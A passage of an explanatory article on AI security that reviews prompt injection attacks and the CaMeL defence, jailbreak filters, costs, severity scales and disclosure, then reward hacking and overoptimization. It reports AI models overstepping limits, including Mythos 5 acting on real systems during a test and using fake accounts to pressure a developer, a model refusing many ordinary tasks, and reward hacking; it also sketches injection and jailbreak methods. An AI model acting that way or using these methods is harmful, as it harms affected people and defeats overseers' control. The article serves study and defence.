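Researchers have broken many such products. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot send out files. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026. In August, a researcher encrypted hidden instructions so that filters failed to recognise them, and got xAI's Grok to send users' chats to an outside address. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data two months after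 xAI learned of the flaw. A similar attack that week extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

These demonstrations showed that the products were vulnerable, but not how many people have lost anything. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now building tools for such attacks. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had launched without protection.

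### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a strict version of this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

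One approach is least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. David C quotes a version for language models from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, while it is reading that text. An assistant could not, for example, open the user's files while reading a stranger's email.

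Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against a policy, shows that such limits can block attacks with little loss of usefulness. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results from Progent's developers on the AgentDojo benchmark, where the system cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Another safeguard is to ask the user before any risky action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions, and that even an alert user may miss data an attacker has encoded in invisible characters. OpenAI tries to ask less often. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent.

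### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Carlini and Tramèr helped design it. CaMeL uses one language model, the planner, to decide which tools to use without seeing any untrusted text, and a second, the reader, to process that text without access to tools.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions for AI assistants to forward the whole inbox.

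1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, shown here in a form adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues:

```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = reader("format this as a schedule", events)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first line and fetches the calendar entries, including the stranger's invitation.
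3. The interpreter passes the entries to the reader. The hidden text may fool the reader, but all the reader can do is return some text.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it. The formatted schedule inherits the restrictions on the calendar entries.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a security policy, which might say that private calendar data can go only to people with permission to read it. If John has permission, the email goes out.

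The program contains no step that forwards the inbox, and nothing in the calendar can add one. The hidden text can't change the address either, because the user supplied it.

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised Monday's meeting. The reader has to find the organiser's address in the calendar, and the stranger's text could make it return the stranger's address instead. The program would then run as the planner wrote it, but send the schedule to the stranger. The policy check in step 5 can prevent this only if somebody has written a suitable policy.

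CaMeL comes close to the separation of instructions and data that Willison wanted. The planner's program works like a database command with blanks, and the untrusted text can only fill the blanks. The language model that reads the text is as easy to fool as before, but the system around it maintains the separation.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. *SecureClaw* (2026), *AgentSys* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which present rival systems, give much worse figures for CaMeL, either from running it or from citing other results. *Agent-Sentry* also used a second set of tests.

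| Source of the CaMeL figures | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers | Provable security | 77% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *AgentSys* | 0% | 30% |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 0.7% | 31% |

The security results roughly agree, but the usefulness results, 77% and 30%, are far apart. The set-up may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the format, and that CaMeL needed it to be reasonably useful. The quality of the model matters too. On a different set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and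 GPT-5.5.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Rival researchers want their own systems to look better, and one of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov, co-wrote the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But even the more favourable figures show a real loss. CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for its own system, and *AgentSys* found that CaMeL used more than twice as many tokens as two other defences that restrict agents from outside the model.

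The benefit is also becoming harder to measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's assistants into teams of agents and ran its attacks on five models. CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the reduction came from two older models. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, perhaps because it associated the test environment with prompt injection.

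### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and many systems now use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. Hidden text in the database included an instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The coordinator never acted on this instruction, but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the extra email.

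Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the data still leaked. The researchers then made the agents pass data to one another separately from instructions, which stopped the remaining attacks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen pose a harder problem, because the planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a long program in advance, with a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer an agent into the wrong branch. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help, because a click at a given point might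 log the user in or delete a file, and the software can't distinguish the two.

Some useful tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, the plan has to come from untrusted text, which CaMeL prevents.

CaMeL also doesn't ensure that an answer is true. In the calendar example, the hidden text can't cause the inbox to be forwarded, but it can make the reader invent a meeting, and John will receive a false schedule. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could make assistants give biased summaries or hide sources. An assistant that summarises teapot reviews in favour of one brand takes no forbidden action, so a policy on tools won't stop it and a test that checks only actions won't detect it. To detect the bias, researchers must again judge the text.

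Finally, CaMeL depends on the planner being trustworthy. If the planner has a backdoor, or misbehaves without any attacker, it can write a harmful program that contains no injected instruction, and the interpreter will run every step the policies allow.

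## Does it work to treat jailbreaks like software flaws?

CaMeL limits what a fooled assistant can do, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. For these cases, AI companies have borrowed methods software companies use to handle flaws. They put several defences around a model in case one fails, pay outsiders to report ways past them, and have begun to rate each report by severity. Layered defences have made the best-protected models much harder to jailbreak. Paid reports and severity ratings have carried over less well from software, partly because a developer can block a jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it.

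### Filters around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's best-documented layer, a pair of filters. One filter reads the user's message. The other rescores the model's answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example prompts and answers for each category. The developers then translate and reword these examples, disguise some as known jailbreaks, and train the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate new examples.

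The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that an untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most for an attacker who has some expertise and lacks only a step or two.

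Anthropic's headline figures come from different versions of the system. In a test of the first version, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000 by finding one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, and under the strictest scoring nobody got more than six answers. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

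A later version was practical to use. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, its filters cut the success rate from 86% for the model alone to 4.4%. These tests were automated, however, and the 3,000 hours of human testing had been done on the earlier version.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a system by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

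The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the first successful jailbreaks.

### Cheaper filters that see both sides

In further testing, some attackers got past the two filters by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others had the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the question could understand it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. They also found that these attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of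 a set of hard science questions in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

The new filter took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a lighter check, called a probe, in front of it. The probe is a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The table compares the versions. A "serious breach" is a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

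| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious breaches on average. If breaches occur independently, there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third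 row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Adding layers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe uses almost no compute.

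### The price of a jailbreak

Even if no defence stops every attacker, a developer can still measure how much work it takes to get through. The UK AI Security Institute measures this in hours. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the institute's testers needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though they eventually broke every model they tried.

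In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures the cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced attacker chose 500 more combinations. The researchers tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half.

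The cost to an attacker who works this way is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, the attacker tries each combination eight times, and one combination in 100 works. The search then costs $0.05 × 8 × 100 = $40, plus about $5 each time the attacker checks a promising combination on 100 more requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
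|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |

The lower figures divide everything the researchers spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks they found, many of which were variations on the same idea. An attacker needs only one, and finding the first costs more than the average. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding the first jailbreak in each domain at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

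The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, calculated from a random search that found no working combinations. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, a random search of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding none. So after 1,000 failures, a researcher can be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work, and can calculate the least an attacker would have to spend. A longer search that also found nothing would give a higher figure for the same model.

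Because the score is a dollar cost, a company that doubled its prices would double its score without improving its safeguards. The estimate also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The automatic grader may also have missed some jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology it missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would tend to fall below the threshold. The researchers still counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3, so the threshold could be reached, but the clean results in biology deserve some suspicion.

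More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies. They call their test a minimum standard. A model that fails it is clearly easy to break, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure. A few days after the leaderboard appeared, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The article is mainly about how researchers report jailbreaks, but it mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

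The gap between companies matters because an attacker can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that security depends heavily on the least secure capable models an attacker can use. A terrorist who is blocked on Fable 5 can try Grok next, so Anthropic's spending on filters protects the public less than it protects Anthropic's own model.

More recent public tests cover newer models but use other measures, so they don't show whether the dollar costs have risen. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one, though one success is far less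 than a universal jailbreak. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and answering harmless ones.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak took one of the leading models off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

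Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read their report and describes what they did in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

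On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all releases of new leading models.

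Anthropic said the government's order cited national security but gave no details. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, officials were concerned about the models' hacking abilities, and Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the order. Later that month the government also asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly for similar reasons, which suggests the concern went beyond one jailbreak.

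Caution was reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that in April the company had judged a model with similar abilities too dangerous for general release. Only the safeguards made Fable 5 different, and someone had got past part of them within three days. An official who learned of this could not have known at once whether the gap was as narrow as Anthropic said.

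*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests by Anthropic that supported the company's account. Three less capable models, including one from another American company and one from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

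The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In a letter to the company, he reportedly wrote that it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

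The new classifier may not offer much protection. When it blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because asking for repairs is what defenders do. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

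### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. For software flaws, companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone can exploit it and how much damage that would do, and labels the score none, low, medium, high or critical.

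After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has the same five labels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
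| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Experts work much faster or gain a dangerous new ability |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

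The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

CVSS also considers ease and damage, but the two scales treat time differently. The jailbreak scale measures what an attacker gains over the tools everyone else has, and that gain shrinks as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and still has the highest CVSS base score, 10. On the jailbreak scale, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it in 2021 would have been severe, but one that does so today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it.

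That is a sensible way to estimate added danger, but it also makes Anthropic's side of the argument a rule in a scale Anthropic drafted. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. The scale could also weaken the pressure on the whole industry to fix jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a safer model scores lower if a competitor's model already gives the same help, so every developer could cite the others' models as a reason to leave its own gaps open.

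The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't rate the chemical weapons jailbreaks that Constitutional Classifiers first targeted. Work on a common standard continues. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

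### What a patch leaves behind

A typical software flaw is in a specific part of the code. For example, a programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by replacing the faulty code with a parameterised query, after which nothing a visitor types can inject SQL there.

During the two-month bug bounty on the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause turned out to be a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Engineers could fix that error without changing what the filter counted as harmful.

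Most jailbreaks have no such location. If Wei and colleagues are right, they arise from conflicts and gaps in the model's training. A new classifier learns to recognise some of the inputs that exploit these, but the conflicts and gaps remain. Timm and colleagues relied on this when they built their attacks. They expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts circulating online, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas.

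A software patch also rarely prevents people from using the program normally, but the Fable 5 classifier blocked some normal use because a defender's request can look identical to an attacker's. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to create what it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Like the designer of a spam filter, the company had to balance blocking harmless requests against letting harmful ones through.

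New versions of a model can also bring back old problems or add new ones. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks in biology that expert attackers had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in each of the other four domains. Software updates sometimes reintroduce old flaws too, but programmers can check whether the repaired lines are still there, whereas a developer who trains a new model has to test its behaviour again.

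The analogy is better in other respects. Security teams also deal with classes of flaws that keep reappearing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. A company that runs its own model can also change the filters for every user at once, while many people take months to install a software update. It can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download. Spam filtering and antivirus software are closer comparisons than patching. They too need constant updates, block some harmless things and miss some harmful ones, yet they are well worth having.

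### Who gets to know?

Companies that pay for reports of software flaws usually want to hear about them before anyone else. The rules for reporting jailbreaks vary widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only for people they accept, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its permission. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and allows publication after coordination with the company, but doesn't pay.

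Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which implies that they are not like software flaws. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting them instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

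There are good reasons for some secrecy. Once a working jailbreak for weapons information appears online, anyone can copy and use it until the company blocks it. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their training method out of their paper to protect the system. Even FAR.AI, which campaigns for openness, removed details of its successful attacks from the public version of its report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers.

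But secrecy also hides how well the companies are doing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play down anything that would embarrass them. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. The draft severity scale makes the problem worse by giving a jailbreak the lowest score for discoverability if the person who reported it keeps quiet.

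The Fable 5 case shows the harm this can do. The Amazon report was not public. Anthropic had sent it to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Everyone else had to judge a national security decision from a government order without details, Anthropic's defence of its own product and the opinion of one expert Anthropic had approached. Her account may well be accurate, but hardly anyone could check it.

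In a later post, Moussouris made a related complaint about the safeguards themselves, writing that "Security through obscurity is still not the answer." She was objecting to filters that stop defenders from finding flaws in their own software, since the flaws remain for attackers to find. Anthropic replies in its draft that it wants to block only discoveries that other widely available models can't make, and admits that its safety margin blocks more than that.

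Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should work even when attackers know its design. Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in some detail, including how much weight the final score gives to the probe and to the classifier. A working attack does need some secrecy, because publishing it gives everyone the means to use it. Software researchers handle this with an embargo, in which they tell the company, wait a few months for a fix and then publish. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports when a flaw affects several companies, and no single company can suppress a report forever.

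Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI, which would grade reports by a common standard and warn every affected developer. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. Embargoes are less effective for jailbreaks, though. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once most users have installed the patch, but attackers may still be able to adapt a blocked jailbreak into another form or use the idea on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that researchers describe their findings in general terms after the embargo and keep the full prompts confidential.

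## What does a threat model miss when no outsider is attacking?

Filters, bug bounties and severity ratings all assume that somebody outside the company wants to misuse the model. Alignment researchers mainly complain that threat models overlook the harm a model can do because of how its developer trained it, with no attacker involved. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) supports work on several subjects it does not discuss, including security, privacy and fairness. It focuses on accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected.

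### Harm that nobody asked for

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods. If it gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, it could also turn off its camera instead of cleaning. This last failure is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training objective without doing what the objective was meant to measure.

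A threat model like Biggio and Roli's starts with the attacker's goal, and in these examples there is no attacker to have one.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

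The testers wanted the model to hack, but only inside the simulation. The failure resembles that of the robot and the vase, since the model did damage while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

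Some similar incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. A model that believed its instructions would have thought it was attacking a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

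### Training as a search for mistakes

The strongest link between the two fields is that training can act like an attacker. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". Reinforcement learning from human feedback searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, much as an evasion attack searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If the reward model mistakenly gives some bad answers high scores, the search tends to find them. This doesn't require intent, because training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are correct.

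Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

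The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. The Best-of-N jailbreak benefits from a judge model's mistakes in much the same way. As Gao and colleagues increased n, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in the gold score and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the result for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

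| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

With these constants, the answer the proxy scores highest out of 22,000 is worse than the one it scores highest out of eight. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by d(α − β log d) instead of d(α − βd).

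Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the search reaches answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Jailbreaks that work through mismatched generalisation exploit a similar gap in safety training. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average, so the true score would not go down.

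Larger proxy reward models and more data delayed the decline in true performance. A larger language model did not make the decline start sooner, although the researchers compared only two sizes. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences and found that nearly the same formula fit the results.

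In one respect, training is much easier to deal with than an attacker, because the developer can stop it. The small-change limit in image research bound only imaginary attackers, but a limit on how far training may move a model binds the training program. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out where to set it. In their simplified mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

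σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log m),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the limit on the KL divergence and m is the number of human comparisons relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds log m, further training has no information left to use and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles log m, so the ceiling rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The predicted dependence on data closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

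These studies probably understate the problem. Both use a gold model that is right by definition, whereas human judges sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a poor player

Reward models and other checkers might become hard to fool as they become more capable. The board game Go is a good place to test this, because programs play it far better than people and learn by playing against an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program could make only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond.

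The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker instead lured KataGo into letting it capture a large, ring-shaped group of stones.

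| KataGo version | Search before each move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Repaired | 4,096 steps, already stronger than any person | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million steps | 72% |

The attacker lost even to amateur Go players, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and beat those programs without a computer's help.

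Training KataGo on examples of the attack did not remove the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR.AI tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. As with image defences, resistance to known attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to new ones. Some of the three stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat them all, mostly with variations on the ring.

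The result is relevant to accidents because KataGo had faced an opponent in every training game. That opponent was always a version of KataGo, so it rarely set traps outside KataGo's own style of play. Years of such games left a weakness that an amateur would not have. But finding the attack took a deliberate search, and nothing in the study suggests that KataGo often loses this way to people who are just trying to play well.

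### Models that check other models

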